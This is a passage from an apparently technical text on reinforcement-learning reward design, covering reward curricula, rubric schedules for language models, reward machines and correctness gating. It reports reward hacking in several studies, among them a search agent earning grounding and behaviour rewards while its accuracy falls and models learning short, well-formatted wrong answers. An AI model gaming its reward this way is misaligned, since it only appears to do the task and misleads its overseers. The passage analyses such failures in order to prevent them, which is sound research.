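Because the two weights add up to 1, the overall size of the reward stays roughly stable as $w$ rises, but the weight of the task's base reward falls. At $w = 0.25$, a unit of auxiliary reward counts a third as much as a unit of base reward, and at $w = 0.75$ it counts three times as much.

In the first stage $w$ is 0, so the agent trains on the task alone. Freitag and colleagues tried three rules for ending this stage:

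- **Predicted return.** The agent has a network that predicts returns, and the stage ends once the return it predicts for the agent's own actions has stayed above 50 for a set period.
- **Task reward.** The stage ends when the average base reward over the last 1,000 steps reaches 0.5, on tasks where the maximum is 1.
- **Plateau.** The stage ends when a line fitted to the recent base reward has a slope below 0.001, provided that the agent earns more than 1.5 times what a random policy earned.

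The first two thresholds need adjusting for each task, so the researchers chose the plateau rule. The rule has an extra condition because the base reward is also flat before learning begins, but this condition assumes positive rewards. If a delivery robot acting randomly returns −25, the threshold is 1.5 times that, or −37.5, and a robot that stands still and returns −20 already passes.

In the second stage, $w$ increases gradually from 0 to its target. In the main experiments, the increase is linear over 200,000 steps, so if the target is 0.5, $w$ is 0.125 after 50,000 steps.

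The method uses SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms that store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. Totals recorded in the first stage would be out of date in the second, so Freitag and colleagues store the base and auxiliary rewards separately and recompute the total with the current $w$ whenever the algorithm draws a sample. A step with a base reward of 0.4 and an auxiliary reward of −0.8 has a total reward of 0.4 in the first stage and −0.2 once $w$ reaches 0.5. This works only for algorithms that learn from old data. GRPO generates fresh answers for its updates, so it has no stored rewards to recompute.

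### What the curriculum gained

Freitag and colleagues compared the curriculum with training on the full reward from the start, using three random seeds per setting. They added behaviour penalties to 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, and to four robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill3. They also used a mobile robot that had to get past obstacles to a goal while driving smoothly, at a set speed and close to a planned path. The figures are averages of both algorithms' results over the end of training.

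| Tasks | Target weight | Measure | Full reward from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 0.5 | Base reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| ManiSkill3 | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The gains were largest where the penalties seem to have discouraged exploration. In one task, agents trained on the full reward never learned to spin an object with a simulated finger, while agents trained with the curriculum did so almost perfectly.

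The total reward was lower with the curriculum in 10 of the 34 combinations of task and algorithm, and tied in three. Many of these differences are within the variation between seeds, but on one task, finger-turn-easy, the base reward was worse too. On other tasks, a lower total didn't necessarily mean a worse policy. On the mobile robot, TD3 earned slightly more reward without the curriculum but reached the goal no more often. Freitag and colleagues attribute the higher reward largely to smaller actions and longer attempts. The behaviour terms add reward at every step, so a slow attempt can accumulate more of it.

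On ManiSkill3, success fell at higher target weights even with the curriculum, and at 0.75 it was close to zero with or without the curriculum. One explanation could be that the final reward no longer favored completing the task, which no schedule can fix. Another could be that the agent lost the skill during the second stage.

The mixing formula caused a related problem on the mobile robot. When the researchers included the reward of 10 for reaching the goal in $r_{\text{base}}$, a target weight of 0.5 halved it. SAC then got more reward by collecting behaviour rewards than by finishing the task. In the main experiments, they kept the goal reward outside the formula, so it stayed at its full value throughout.

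The paper's abstract describes reusing samples as critical for stability, but the supporting experiment used only two tasks and two seeds. Emptying the replay buffer or resetting the networks at the switch made training less steady, but neither changed final performance much. The slow rise of $w$ may have reduced the effect of emptying the buffer, because the agent gathered plenty of new data while $w$ was still small. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method that switched to the full reward at once. In that version, the network weights from the first stage mattered most, and emptying the buffer made little difference. The networks and the buffer may each preserve enough of the first skill to make up for losing the other.

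Pathare and colleagues, however, added reward terms in three stages in their work on autonomous trucks and found the approach largely ineffective, according to Freitag and colleagues.

### Schedules for longer tasks and more penalties

Picking up a box and delivering it takes several skills in a fixed order, whereas a two-stage schedule treats the task as one skill. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots with arms to do this task alone or in pairs. They divided it into seven stages, starting with idle and ending with the box released at the goal, and gave each stage its own rewards. A robot must meet a condition to reach the next stage, which rules out shortcuts such as kicking the box to its destination.

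After every attempt, the weight $\rho_j$ of each stage reward changes according to where the attempt ended:

$$\rho_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(K\rho_j,\; \mu_j) & \text{if the attempt ended in the stage that reward } j \text{ belongs to} \\ \max(\rho_j / K,\; \mu_{\min}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The multiplier $K$ sets how fast the weights change, $\mu_j$ is the maximum weight and $\mu_{\min}$ the minimum. The maximum for lifting is 100. If $K$ were 2 and three attempts in a row ended with the robot holding a box it hadn't lifted, the lifting weight could go from 20 to 40, 80 and then 100, while the weights for other stages halved each time until they reached the minimum. Once a robot has completed the whole task five times in a row, the weights stay fixed. The schedule adjusts weights based on the stage reached, whereas some other methods use the measured level of each reward.

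In 500 simulated trials, single robots succeeded 93.6% of the time and took 10.8 seconds on average. The best alternative, which trained a separate policy for each stage, succeeded 91.2% of the time and took 13.3 seconds. The difference in success rate could be due to chance, but the difference in time is too large for that. Another method with separate policies succeeded in 52.8% of trials, and a single policy trained with an earlier staged reward never succeeded. On real hardware, a single robot delivered the box in eight of nine trials.

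A simpler test shows why the weights of finished stages need care. A robot had to touch four points in order with its gripper. When An and colleagues held the rewards for finished stages at their maximum, the robot got stuck before the last point for about 3,000 training iterations, because the new reward was small next to what it already received. When they cut those rewards to the minimum, the robot never got past the first stage, because moving on meant giving up a reward it could already earn for one it couldn't. It was in much the same position as Marklund and colleagues' agent, which stopped at the subgoal.

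For walking robots, designers often have many penalties and one main task, so a single coefficient can control them all. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, trained policies on up to 50 legged robots with two rewards for following a commanded velocity and 19 penalties for things like high torque, slipping feet and abrupt actions. Leaving out the time step, the reward has the form

$$r = \max\big(r_{\text{tracking}} + c\,(b - p),\; 0\big) + c\,b$$

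where $p$ is the weighted sum of the penalties and $b$ a small bonus for staying upright. The coefficient $c$ rises from 0 to 1 as performance improves. All the penalties grow together, so the exchange rates between them never change, and the designer has one schedule to tune instead of 19. The maximum stops the penalties from pushing the reward below zero, which might otherwise teach a clumsy robot to end the attempt early by falling.

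The same coefficient also controls how much the robots' bodies vary, starting with the standard designs and expanding to the full range of altered masses, limbs and motors. Because the bodies become harder to control as the penalties become stricter, the results can't show how much the penalty schedule contributed.

### Rubrics for language models

A rubric is a list of criteria scored by a judge, usually another language model. It lets the reward cover qualities that no simple program can check, but it also adds many terms to the sum at once, some much harder to satisfy than others.

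Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuCL*, used a schedule to train a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images. A stronger model proposed 20 criteria, and the researchers tested them on 2,000 samples from the untrained model. They kept six that applied to almost every question and divided them by pass rate. The four easy criteria include whether the objects mentioned are really in the picture. The two hard ones are whether the steps are coherent and whether visual evidence supports them. The reward combines these with a check of the final answer:

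$$r = 0.7\, r_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,\bar{r}_{\text{easy}} + \lambda\,\bar{r}_{\text{hard}}\big]$$

At first $\lambda$ is 0. Once the average easy score has stayed at 0.9 or above for 20 training steps in a row, $\lambda$ rises to 1 along an S-shaped curve.

Chen and colleagues justify the order by how noisy each criterion is. If a criterion gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean is $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$. This ratio is 0.33 for a pass rate of 90% and 4.4 for 5%, so rare successes give an unreliable signal. The argument supports postponing hard criteria, but it doesn't show that a model learns much from easy ones. A criterion that every answer passes would rank best by this measure, but a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from it.

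The average score over seven benchmarks was 60.06%. The paper's headline gain of 7.83 points is over the untrained model, and most of it comes from ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.23% |
| Answer reward only | 57.13% |
| All six criteria with equal weight throughout | 57.56% |
| Curriculum with a straight-line rise | 58.41% |
| Curriculum with an S-shaped rise | 60.06% |

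The schedule itself therefore added 2.5 points over the same criteria with fixed weights. About half of the difference between the two curves comes from a single object-counting benchmark, so the shape of the curve may matter less than the table suggests.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had a different reason for a schedule. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. When they trained on one criterion, such as plot coherence, the score on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps, before the model has time to exploit the last one. With $k$ criteria in use, where $k$ is at least 2, the weights are

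$$w_{\text{newest}} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad w_{\text{each earlier one}} = \frac{1}{2(k-1)}$$

The fifth criterion thus enters with a weight of 0.5, and the other four get 0.125 each. On each criterion, the judge compares every pair of stories in a group, and a story's reward is the share of the other stories it beats.

Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. But the method combines two changes, the schedule and the pairwise judging, which the researchers tested separately. The table gives win rates against the untrained model on FictionBench, a story-writing benchmark, and improvements on HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions.

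| Schedule | Judging | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | Absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.26% |
| Fixed rubric | Pairwise | 69.6% | – |
| Curriculum | Absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.40% |
| Curriculum | Pairwise | 73.9% | 14.60% |

For stories, most of the gain came from pairwise judging. Adding the curriculum raised results by 4.3 points with pairwise judging but slightly lowered them when the judge gave absolute scores. On another writing benchmark, pairwise judging scored higher without the curriculum (82.0) than with it (80.9). Three random orders of the criteria gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, none worse than the researchers' chosen order, so the curriculum's benefit can't depend on a careful progression from easy to hard. On HealthBench, by contrast, the curriculum accounted for most of the gain. Motwani and colleagues suggest that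 health criteria are easier to verify, so a judge can score them reliably without comparing answers.

### Switching too early or too late

Freitag and colleagues tested fixed switching times on five tasks. Switching after 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as the automatic rules. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse, but still better than using no curriculum. The speed of the change mattered less, with gradual changes performing only slightly better than an instant switch. So the first stage has to last long enough for the agent to learn the task, but beyond that the exact switching time made little difference.

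Chen and colleagues' rubric schedule was more sensitive. Requiring the easy score to stay high for only 10 steps instead of 20 lowered the average from 60.06% to 57.81%, about the same as with fixed weights. They suspect that a brief run of good scores triggered the switch too soon. Requiring 30 steps lowered the average by only 0.4 points.

Some reward terms do particular harm early in training. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained the visual reasoning model in *VL-Cogito* on easy, then medium, then hard questions, and rewarded the length of its reasoning only in the hard stage. When none of the model's answers to a question is correct, this reward encourages longer ones. Early in training, many answers count as wrong only because of their format, so the researchers think the reward would encourage long answers to questions that don't need them. Over ten benchmarks, plain GRPO averaged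 58.1%, GRPO with the length reward from the start 58.6%, GRPO with staged questions alone 58.9%, and the full method 59.5%. These four runs don't separate the effect of the reward's timing from that of the question order, so they only weakly support delaying the reward.

The average reward in that experiment dipped when the length reward was added and then recovered. A new penalty lowers the total reward even if the policy behaves as before, so a drop at that point doesn't show that the policy got worse. The designer needs the task metric to tell whether it did.

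A switch can also come too late or not at all. On one of Freitag and colleagues' swimming tasks, the agent never reached the threshold for predicted return or for task reward, so runs using either threshold never introduced the behaviour penalty. For that reason, they had the highest base rewards in the comparison. Someone choosing a switching rule by base reward alone would have picked one that never added the penalty.

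### Forgetting and bad habits

A policy can lose its first skill while learning the next, especially when the two conflict. An and colleagues saw this when pairs of robots learned to lower a box at the goal after learning to lift it. The robots began to forget how to lift, and more attempts ended with the box grasped but still on the ground. The schedule then raised the weight on the lifting reward again, which a schedule that only moves forward cannot do, and the robots relearned how to lift.

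Keeping some weight on the earlier terms is simpler. Motwani and colleagues always reserve half of the total weight for old criteria, although each one's share shrinks as the list grows. In RuCL, the easy criteria have no weight once $\lambda$ reaches 1. Chen and colleagues report that scores on the easy criteria stayed high anyway, perhaps because coherent reasoning from visual evidence depends on looking at the right objects. A skill that the later criteria don't depend on wouldn't be protected in this way.

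Habits from an early stage can also outlast the reward that produced them. In the best alternative that An and colleagues tested, the robot learned to lift the box without any reward for carrying it afterwards. It held its arm out sideways, which was good enough for lifting, but it kept doing so while walking and risked losing its balance. In the method that succeeded 52.8% of the time, the robot first learned to stand close to the box, and then had trouble lifting it from that position.

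The delivery robot could learn this kind of habit if its designer postponed the collision penalty. Without the penalty, the shortcut past the trolley returns 7.5 and the detour returns 3, so the robot learns the shortcut. After the designer adds the penalty, the detour is better, but the robot can't discover this if it never tries the detour. Postponing the penalty would be unacceptable anyway for a real robot working near people.

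An and colleagues reduce this risk by giving later stages a small weight from the beginning, so that the robot can learn to lift in a way that also suits carrying. This is harder to do with penalties. Even if the energy penalty were cut to a tenth, or 0.005 per second, wandering would still be worse than standing still unless about 5% of attempts ended in a delivery, and an untrained robot may not deliver that often.

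## Making rewards depend on context

A reward curriculum changes the weights during training, but at any given point it still scores every attempt with the same weighted sum. For some goals, no weighted sum works, because how much one term should count depends on the other terms or on what happened earlier in the attempt.

### What fixed weights can't select

Suppose the delivery robot has two floors to serve and three possible policies. It can deliver 10 parcels a day on the first floor and none on the second, do the reverse, or split its time between the floors and deliver only 4 on each because it loses time in the lift. The scores are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the owner prefers the last.

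With positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the three policies earn $10w_1$, $10w_2$ and $4(w_1 + w_2)$. The larger of the first two is at least their average, $5(w_1 + w_2)$, so a single-floor policy earns the most whatever the weights. If the lift were faster and the robot could deliver 6 on each floor, equal weights would select serving both floors. Tuning the weights fails to select a compromise only when the compromise scores below an average of the single-floor policies.

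A different rule, such as scoring each policy by its worse floor, gives 0, 0 and 4 and selects the compromise. But the designer has to specify whether to take the minimum before or after averaging over days. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose a floor averages 5 parcels a day on each. Taking the minimum of those averages gives 5, so this policy beats the compromise. Taking the minimum each day and then averaging gives 0. An owner who wants both floors served every day needs the daily version. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to state an objective and treats these two as separate kinds.

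### Rewards without memory

Most reward functions also ignore how the agent reached its current state. They depend only on that state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that such rewards cannot express some tasks. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. Four policies satisfy it, one for each direction, and no such reward makes those four better than all the others.

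A smaller case shows why. An agent visits two states and has the same two actions in each. The designer accepts only the two policies that use a different action in each state. If the reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so repeating one action is also optimal, even though the designer rejects that.

The theorem also covers tasks stated as a ranking of policies or of whole attempts. For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

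Their standard is demanding because it requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. A designer who wants the agent to keep moving in one direction, but doesn't care which, can just reward moves north. In practice, problems arise when the right reward depends on information missing from the state.

### Reward machines

Suppose the delivery robot must collect a parcel from a depot before it goes to the door, but its state includes only its position. Its state at the door is then the same with or without the parcel. A memoryless reward function must therefore reward both kinds of arrival or neither, and if it rewards both, the robot will skip the depot.

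Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, add just enough memory to tell the two apart. A reward machine has a finite set of states of its own. Events in the environment move it from one to another, and its current state determines what the agent earns. This one handles the depot:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | Robot reaches the door | No parcel | 0 |
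| No parcel | Robot reaches the depot | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot reaches the depot | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot reaches the door | Finished | 10 |

In symbols, a labelling function $L$ reports which events occurred on a step. If the machine is in state $u_t$, then in the simplest version

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(u_t, L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big), \qquad R_{t+1} = \delta_r\big(u_t, L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

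where $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ are the columns for the next state and the reward. The reward now depends on history, but only through $u_t$, so it is memoryless again over pairs of environment state and machine state. The policy has to observe the machine state too, because a robot halfway along the corridor needs to know whether to head for the depot or the door. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning then work on the pairs, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes.

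The machine can also speed up learning, because the agent can use one real step to work out the reward it would have received in every machine state. A robot that reaches the door empty-handed therefore still learns the reward for arriving with a parcel. The machine is unnecessary if the robot already has a sensor that detects whether its tray is full, because the state then includes that information.

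A finite reward machine can require three parcels, or any fixed number, but it can't keep an unlimited count. Classical reward machines also give a fixed reward for each transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to rewards that vary by chance. Someone also has to write a labelling function for each environment and task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) replace this function with formulas over the agent's ordinary observations, and get the same results as existing methods. The reward can still be wrong if an event is measured badly. For example, if the event "delivered" is based on the scale in the tray, the agent still gets the reward for tipping the parcel out.

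Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines and nonlinear functions of the expected return can each express objectives that the other can't, so neither memory nor a rule like "score the worse floor" replaces the other. They found no method that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

With language models, the context that matters most is usually whether the answer is right. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Accuracy alone couldn't distinguish an agent that looked things up from one that guessed from memory, so Verma rewarded behaviour as well. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

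$$R = f + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a V$$

- $f$ is F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer.
- $G$ rewards grounding, meaning that the words of the answer appear in the passages the agent retrieved.
- $C$ is a cost for each search or turn.
- $D$ penalises redundant searches.
- $V$ penalises malformed search commands.

The task metric was exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference. At step 500 it averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but exact match had fallen to about 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with answers growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

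Verma's explanation is that the agent could collect the behaviour terms without answering correctly, which is the mechanism in Li and colleagues' theorem. The failed attempt with a longer limit is decent evidence that truncation wasn't the root cause, but it doesn't test Verma's further claim that different weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere. Verma also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the log shows about one search per question at step 1,000. That looks more like an agent economizing on searches than one searching a lot to appear diligent.

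### Multiplying by correctness

Verma's remedy keeps the five terms and changes how they combine. Let $A$ stand for the four behaviour terms together, $w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a V$. The new reward is

$$R = f + g(f)\,A, \qquad g(f) = f \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(f) = \frac{f}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

The factor $g(f)$ is a gate. The table gives its value, and the total reward for an agent that behaves well ($A = 0.5$) and for one that behaves very badly ($A = -1.5$).

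| F1 | Gate | Reward if $A = 0.5$ | Reward if $A = -1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.126 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.386 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.656 | 0.033 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 0.934 | −0.002 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.366 | −0.097 |

A completely wrong answer now gets no reward for good behaviour, which closes the loophole. The gate is less strict than in Verma's summary, where behaviour is rewarded only when the answer is correct. The share of the behaviour reward that an answer gets rises almost in proportion to its F1, and an answer that half overlaps with the reference gets 43%. F1 also depends on wording. In one sample log entry, the agent correctly names Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso, but because it answers in a sentence, its F1 is 0.31 and it gets only about a quarter of the behaviour reward.

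With GRPO, the advantage of a smooth gate over an all-or-nothing one is that it separates nearly right answers from badly wrong ones. Verma argues for a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need this because it only compares scores and never differentiates the reward.

The gate also multiplies the penalties. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the agent searched once or made twenty malformed, repetitive searches, while a right answer receives 73% of each penalty. Once the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than $1/0.731$, or about 1.37, a right answer scores lower than a wrong one, as it does for the agent with bad habits in the last column of the table. Whether this happens in training depends on the reward weights. If each search carried a penalty of 0.1 and there were no other penalties or grounding reward, a right answer would score below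 a wrong one after 14 searches.

Lighter penalties on failures can be useful. For example, the energy penalty of 0.05 per second led an untrained delivery robot to learn to stand still. If the designer applies this penalty only to attempts that deliver, then, ignoring collisions, a lucky delivery after 100 seconds returns −5 and a failed attempt returns −20, the same as standing still. Wandering is then never worse than standing still, and the designer doesn't need to schedule the penalty. The collision penalty should still apply to failed attempts, because otherwise a robot that was going to fail anyway could hit people without penalty.

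Designers can avoid the reversal by gating only the bonuses. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains another search agent, multiplies its bonus for search effort by the accuracy reward but subtracts the penalties for bad format and repetition whatever the answer. For any given behaviour, a right answer then always scores above a wrong one, except where the paper's limits on the total reward make them equal. (The bonus pays for more searching, which Verma's reward charges for. Its designers wanted the agent to try several phrasings of a query.)

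### What the ablations support

Verma tested the design by changing one part at a time. Unless the table indicates otherwise, the runs used Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens that most reduce the model's exploration.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctness term alone | Collapsed, with needless searches; Verma stopped it at about step 600 |
| All five terms, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
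| Gate, without Clip-Cov | Survived, but zigzagged and got worse at questions needing several searches |
| Gate with a constant value | Worst of the four, according to Verma |

Training with the plain sum did not collapse here, although it had in the original run. So the gate seems to have improved the agent without being what prevented collapse, and Verma says so too. If the constant gate multiplied the behaviour terms by the same number for every answer, it was just another weighted sum.

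The collapse with correctness alone is the most surprising result because it suggests that auxiliary terms can protect the main one. Verma argues that a single reward stops guiding the model once it has learned what it can from that reward, while several different rewards seldom stop being useful at the same time. In GRPO, for example, correctness gives no update when all the answers in a group are equally right, but differences in cost or grounding still do. However, Li and colleagues trained on correctness alone for 500 steps on mathematics and programming without a collapse, so one failed run on a search task doesn't show that auxiliary terms are a general safeguard.

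The evidence on single terms is even weaker. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the cost term at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty had not started. Verma also tried standardising each term separately, which had helped Liu and colleagues on tool calling. None of four variants beat the gated reward, which Verma attributes to the method giving correctness no more influence than redundancy. But this is a weak test, because one variant crashed and another ran out of memory.

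Verma's results come from very few runs, and by the book's own calculation, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs of each version. The best agent averaged 30.8% in one test and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset, and Verma has not reconciled the two scores. It ranked first in both tests. In a separate comparison on six benchmarks, the gated agent averaged 28.2%, below the 33.9% published for Search-R1, an earlier agent with 3 billion parameters, though it scored higher on two of the six. The case for gating needs better evidence, and Li and colleagues provide some.

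### Trust-Anchored Gating

Verma decided in advance that correctness was the main term. Trust-Anchored Gating, Li and colleagues' method, picks the main term, or anchor, by experiment. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measures how far each copy has moved from the original model $\pi_0$. For the copy $\pi_k$ trained on reward $k$, the drift is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]}{\text{average answer length in tokens}}$$

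Drift is calculated from answers generated by the trained copy. It is the average, over all their tokens, of the logarithm of the copy's probability for each token divided by the original model's. The reward with the smallest drift becomes the anchor. The idea is that the original model would almost never produce a shortcut such as answering every question with the same negative number, so a copy that has learned one drifts a long way.

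The direction of the comparison matters because the original model's answers hardly ever contain the shortcut, so a measure based on them barely registers it. If 5% of a copy's behaviour is new, that measure can rise by at most about 0.05, however strange the new behaviour is. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using it would have made brevity the anchor, with a drift of 0.15 against 0.68 for correctness. Measured on the copies' own answers, the drifts were 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. Measuring drift this way made correctness the anchor in every setting the researchers tried.

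A reward term can cause little drift without being important, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A reward that nearly every answer already earns, say for politeness, would give GRPO almost nothing to learn from, so the copy trained on it would hardly drift and politeness would become the anchor. A designer who already knows which term matters most can choose it as the anchor and skip the extra training runs.

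With the anchor $R_m$ chosen, and every reward either 0 or 1, the combined reward is

$$R = R_m \cdot \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

where the sums run over the auxiliary rewards and each $\lambda_k$ sets the size of a bonus. With one auxiliary reward and $\lambda = 1$, a correct and short answer earns 1, a correct long one 0.5, and a wrong one 0 whatever its length. There are only bonuses, so a right answer can't fall below a wrong one.

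Li and colleagues prove that this reverses the failure in their three-action model. An answer that succeeds only on the auxiliary reward scores 0, the lowest possible score, so its advantage in GRPO is never positive. The average update leads to the main action from any starting policy and for any positive $\lambda$, provided that the anchor is the main reward, the main action can succeed, and the two rewards don't always occur together.

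These results come from the experiments in which equal weights had reduced the models to nine-token guesses. They are for the 4-billion-parameter model with a reward for answers under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of new problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Solved in one attempt | Average length | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 50.3% | 310 tokens | 11.8% |
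| Sum of the two | 0.220 | 20.7% | 9 tokens | 20.7% |
| Pays only if both succeed | 0.219 | 20.5% | 9 tokens | 20.5% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 43.8% | 175 tokens | 33.2% |

The stricter gate in the third row failed as badly as the sum. It gives no reward for long correct answers, so training doesn't reinforce correct solutions until the model can produce short ones. Rewarding correctness by itself is therefore an essential part of the rule.

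With gating, accuracy on a single attempt was still 6.5 points lower than with a reward for correctness alone. Short wrong answers made up about 37% of all answers, compared with 8%, even though they earned nothing. The model probably learned to be brief on problems it could solve, then did the same on problems it couldn't. Accuracy dropped more for two Llama models with a limit of 128 tokens, from 76.6% to 65.7% and 62.7%.

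The gated models matched or slightly beat correctness-only training when the auxiliary reward was for negative answers, which are almost never right. In programming, the smaller model's pass@4 was 0.355 with a gated reward for speed, compared with 0.325 for correctness alone, and its programs ran faster. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered little. In the brevity test, values from 0.25 to 4 all gave the smaller model single-attempt scores between 25.4% and 28.2%.

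### Weights that follow the weakest term

Yuan and colleagues, whose model had learned to give short, tidy, wrong answers, kept the sum and let its weights change. Their method tracks a running mean $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and recent change $\Delta_i$ for each of the $K$ rewards. Every few steps it computes

$$U_i = \mathrm{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}\right)\mathrm{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

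Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$ turns any number into a positive one. The three factors raise the weight of a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.25 while format and length both average 0.95. With $k_s = 5$, and ignoring the other two factors, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.45, and format and length get about 0.27 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns 0.55, while a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.45. Under equal weights, the wrong answer would earn more.

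The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The third row shows an earlier scheme that adjusts weights using only the recent change in each reward.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Weights based on recent change | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues' weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

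Only the last method improved on the untrained model's accuracy, but it lost about 25 points of format and length. Its overall score, which the paper calculates as the plain average of the three columns, was 66.8, compared with 75.4 for fixed weights. Most designers would still prefer it because a well-formatted wrong answer is of little use, but an equal average doesn't account for that preference. The trade-off was much smaller for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which gained 2.7 points of accuracy and lost less than one point each on format and length. On ASQA, a test of answers with citations, both correctness and citation quality improved.

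The method raised accuracy here because accuracy was the term lagging behind. By default it gives no term fixed priority, so if brevity were lagging, the same formula would shift weight to brevity, which might reduce accuracy. Designers can give some terms a permanently larger share, but then they have to choose weights again. A gate keeps the priority fixed whichever term is lagging.

### When success is too rare to open the gate

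A gate can only shape behaviour on attempts that succeed. The model trained on FlowFree puzzles solved only about 2% of its problems. Under a strict gate, a model like that learns nothing from most GRPO groups, because they contain no correct answer. A plain sum would train it on those groups to be brief or tidy instead. The gate prevents these harmful updates, but it doesn't bring the model any closer to a correct answer.

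Li and colleagues' theorem has the same limit. If no action ever earns the main reward, the policy never changes. They came close to this case in an experiment that trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on problems of which it could solve only about 6%. Training on correctness alone raised its accuracy to 20.1%, the gated reward to 17.9% and the plain sum to 17.2%, even though the sum had shortened its answers to about eight tokens. Guessing was nearly as good as anything else the model had learned to do, so the gate had little accuracy to preserve.

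F1 gives partial credit, so many imperfect answers opened Verma's gate a little, which made gating easier. For tasks scored without partial credit, Verma suggests training the model on worked examples, adding partial credit or starting with easier problems before gating the behaviour terms.

For an agent that fills in web forms, Verma sorts the reward terms by when they should apply. Penalties for unsafe actions, invalid commands and repeated loops apply from the start, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The agent gets progress rewards only when a program confirms that the form contains the right values, since a reward for clicking on fields would teach it to click. Efficiency bonuses depend on how much of the task the agent completes. Early in training, verified progress can earn part of the bonus, and later the bonus can require full success.

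The terms outside the gate need care, because the agent can collect any bonus there without finishing the task. Verma's list includes a standing reward for well-formed output, which is the kind of easy term that took over in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. A penalty for malformed output is safer if it is small, but a large one could teach an agent to stop trying if it nearly always fails.

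## Constraints, caps and other safeguards

A gate controls when a term counts toward the reward, but it doesn't limit how much harm the agent may do. Neither does the delivery robot's collision penalty of 5, because the robot will still hit a trolley whenever that saves more than 50 seconds. If the robot's owner will accept a collision on at most one trip in a hundred, stating that limit directly is simpler than searching for a penalty that produces it.

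### Constraints and their multipliers

A constrained problem keeps the reward and the limit apart:

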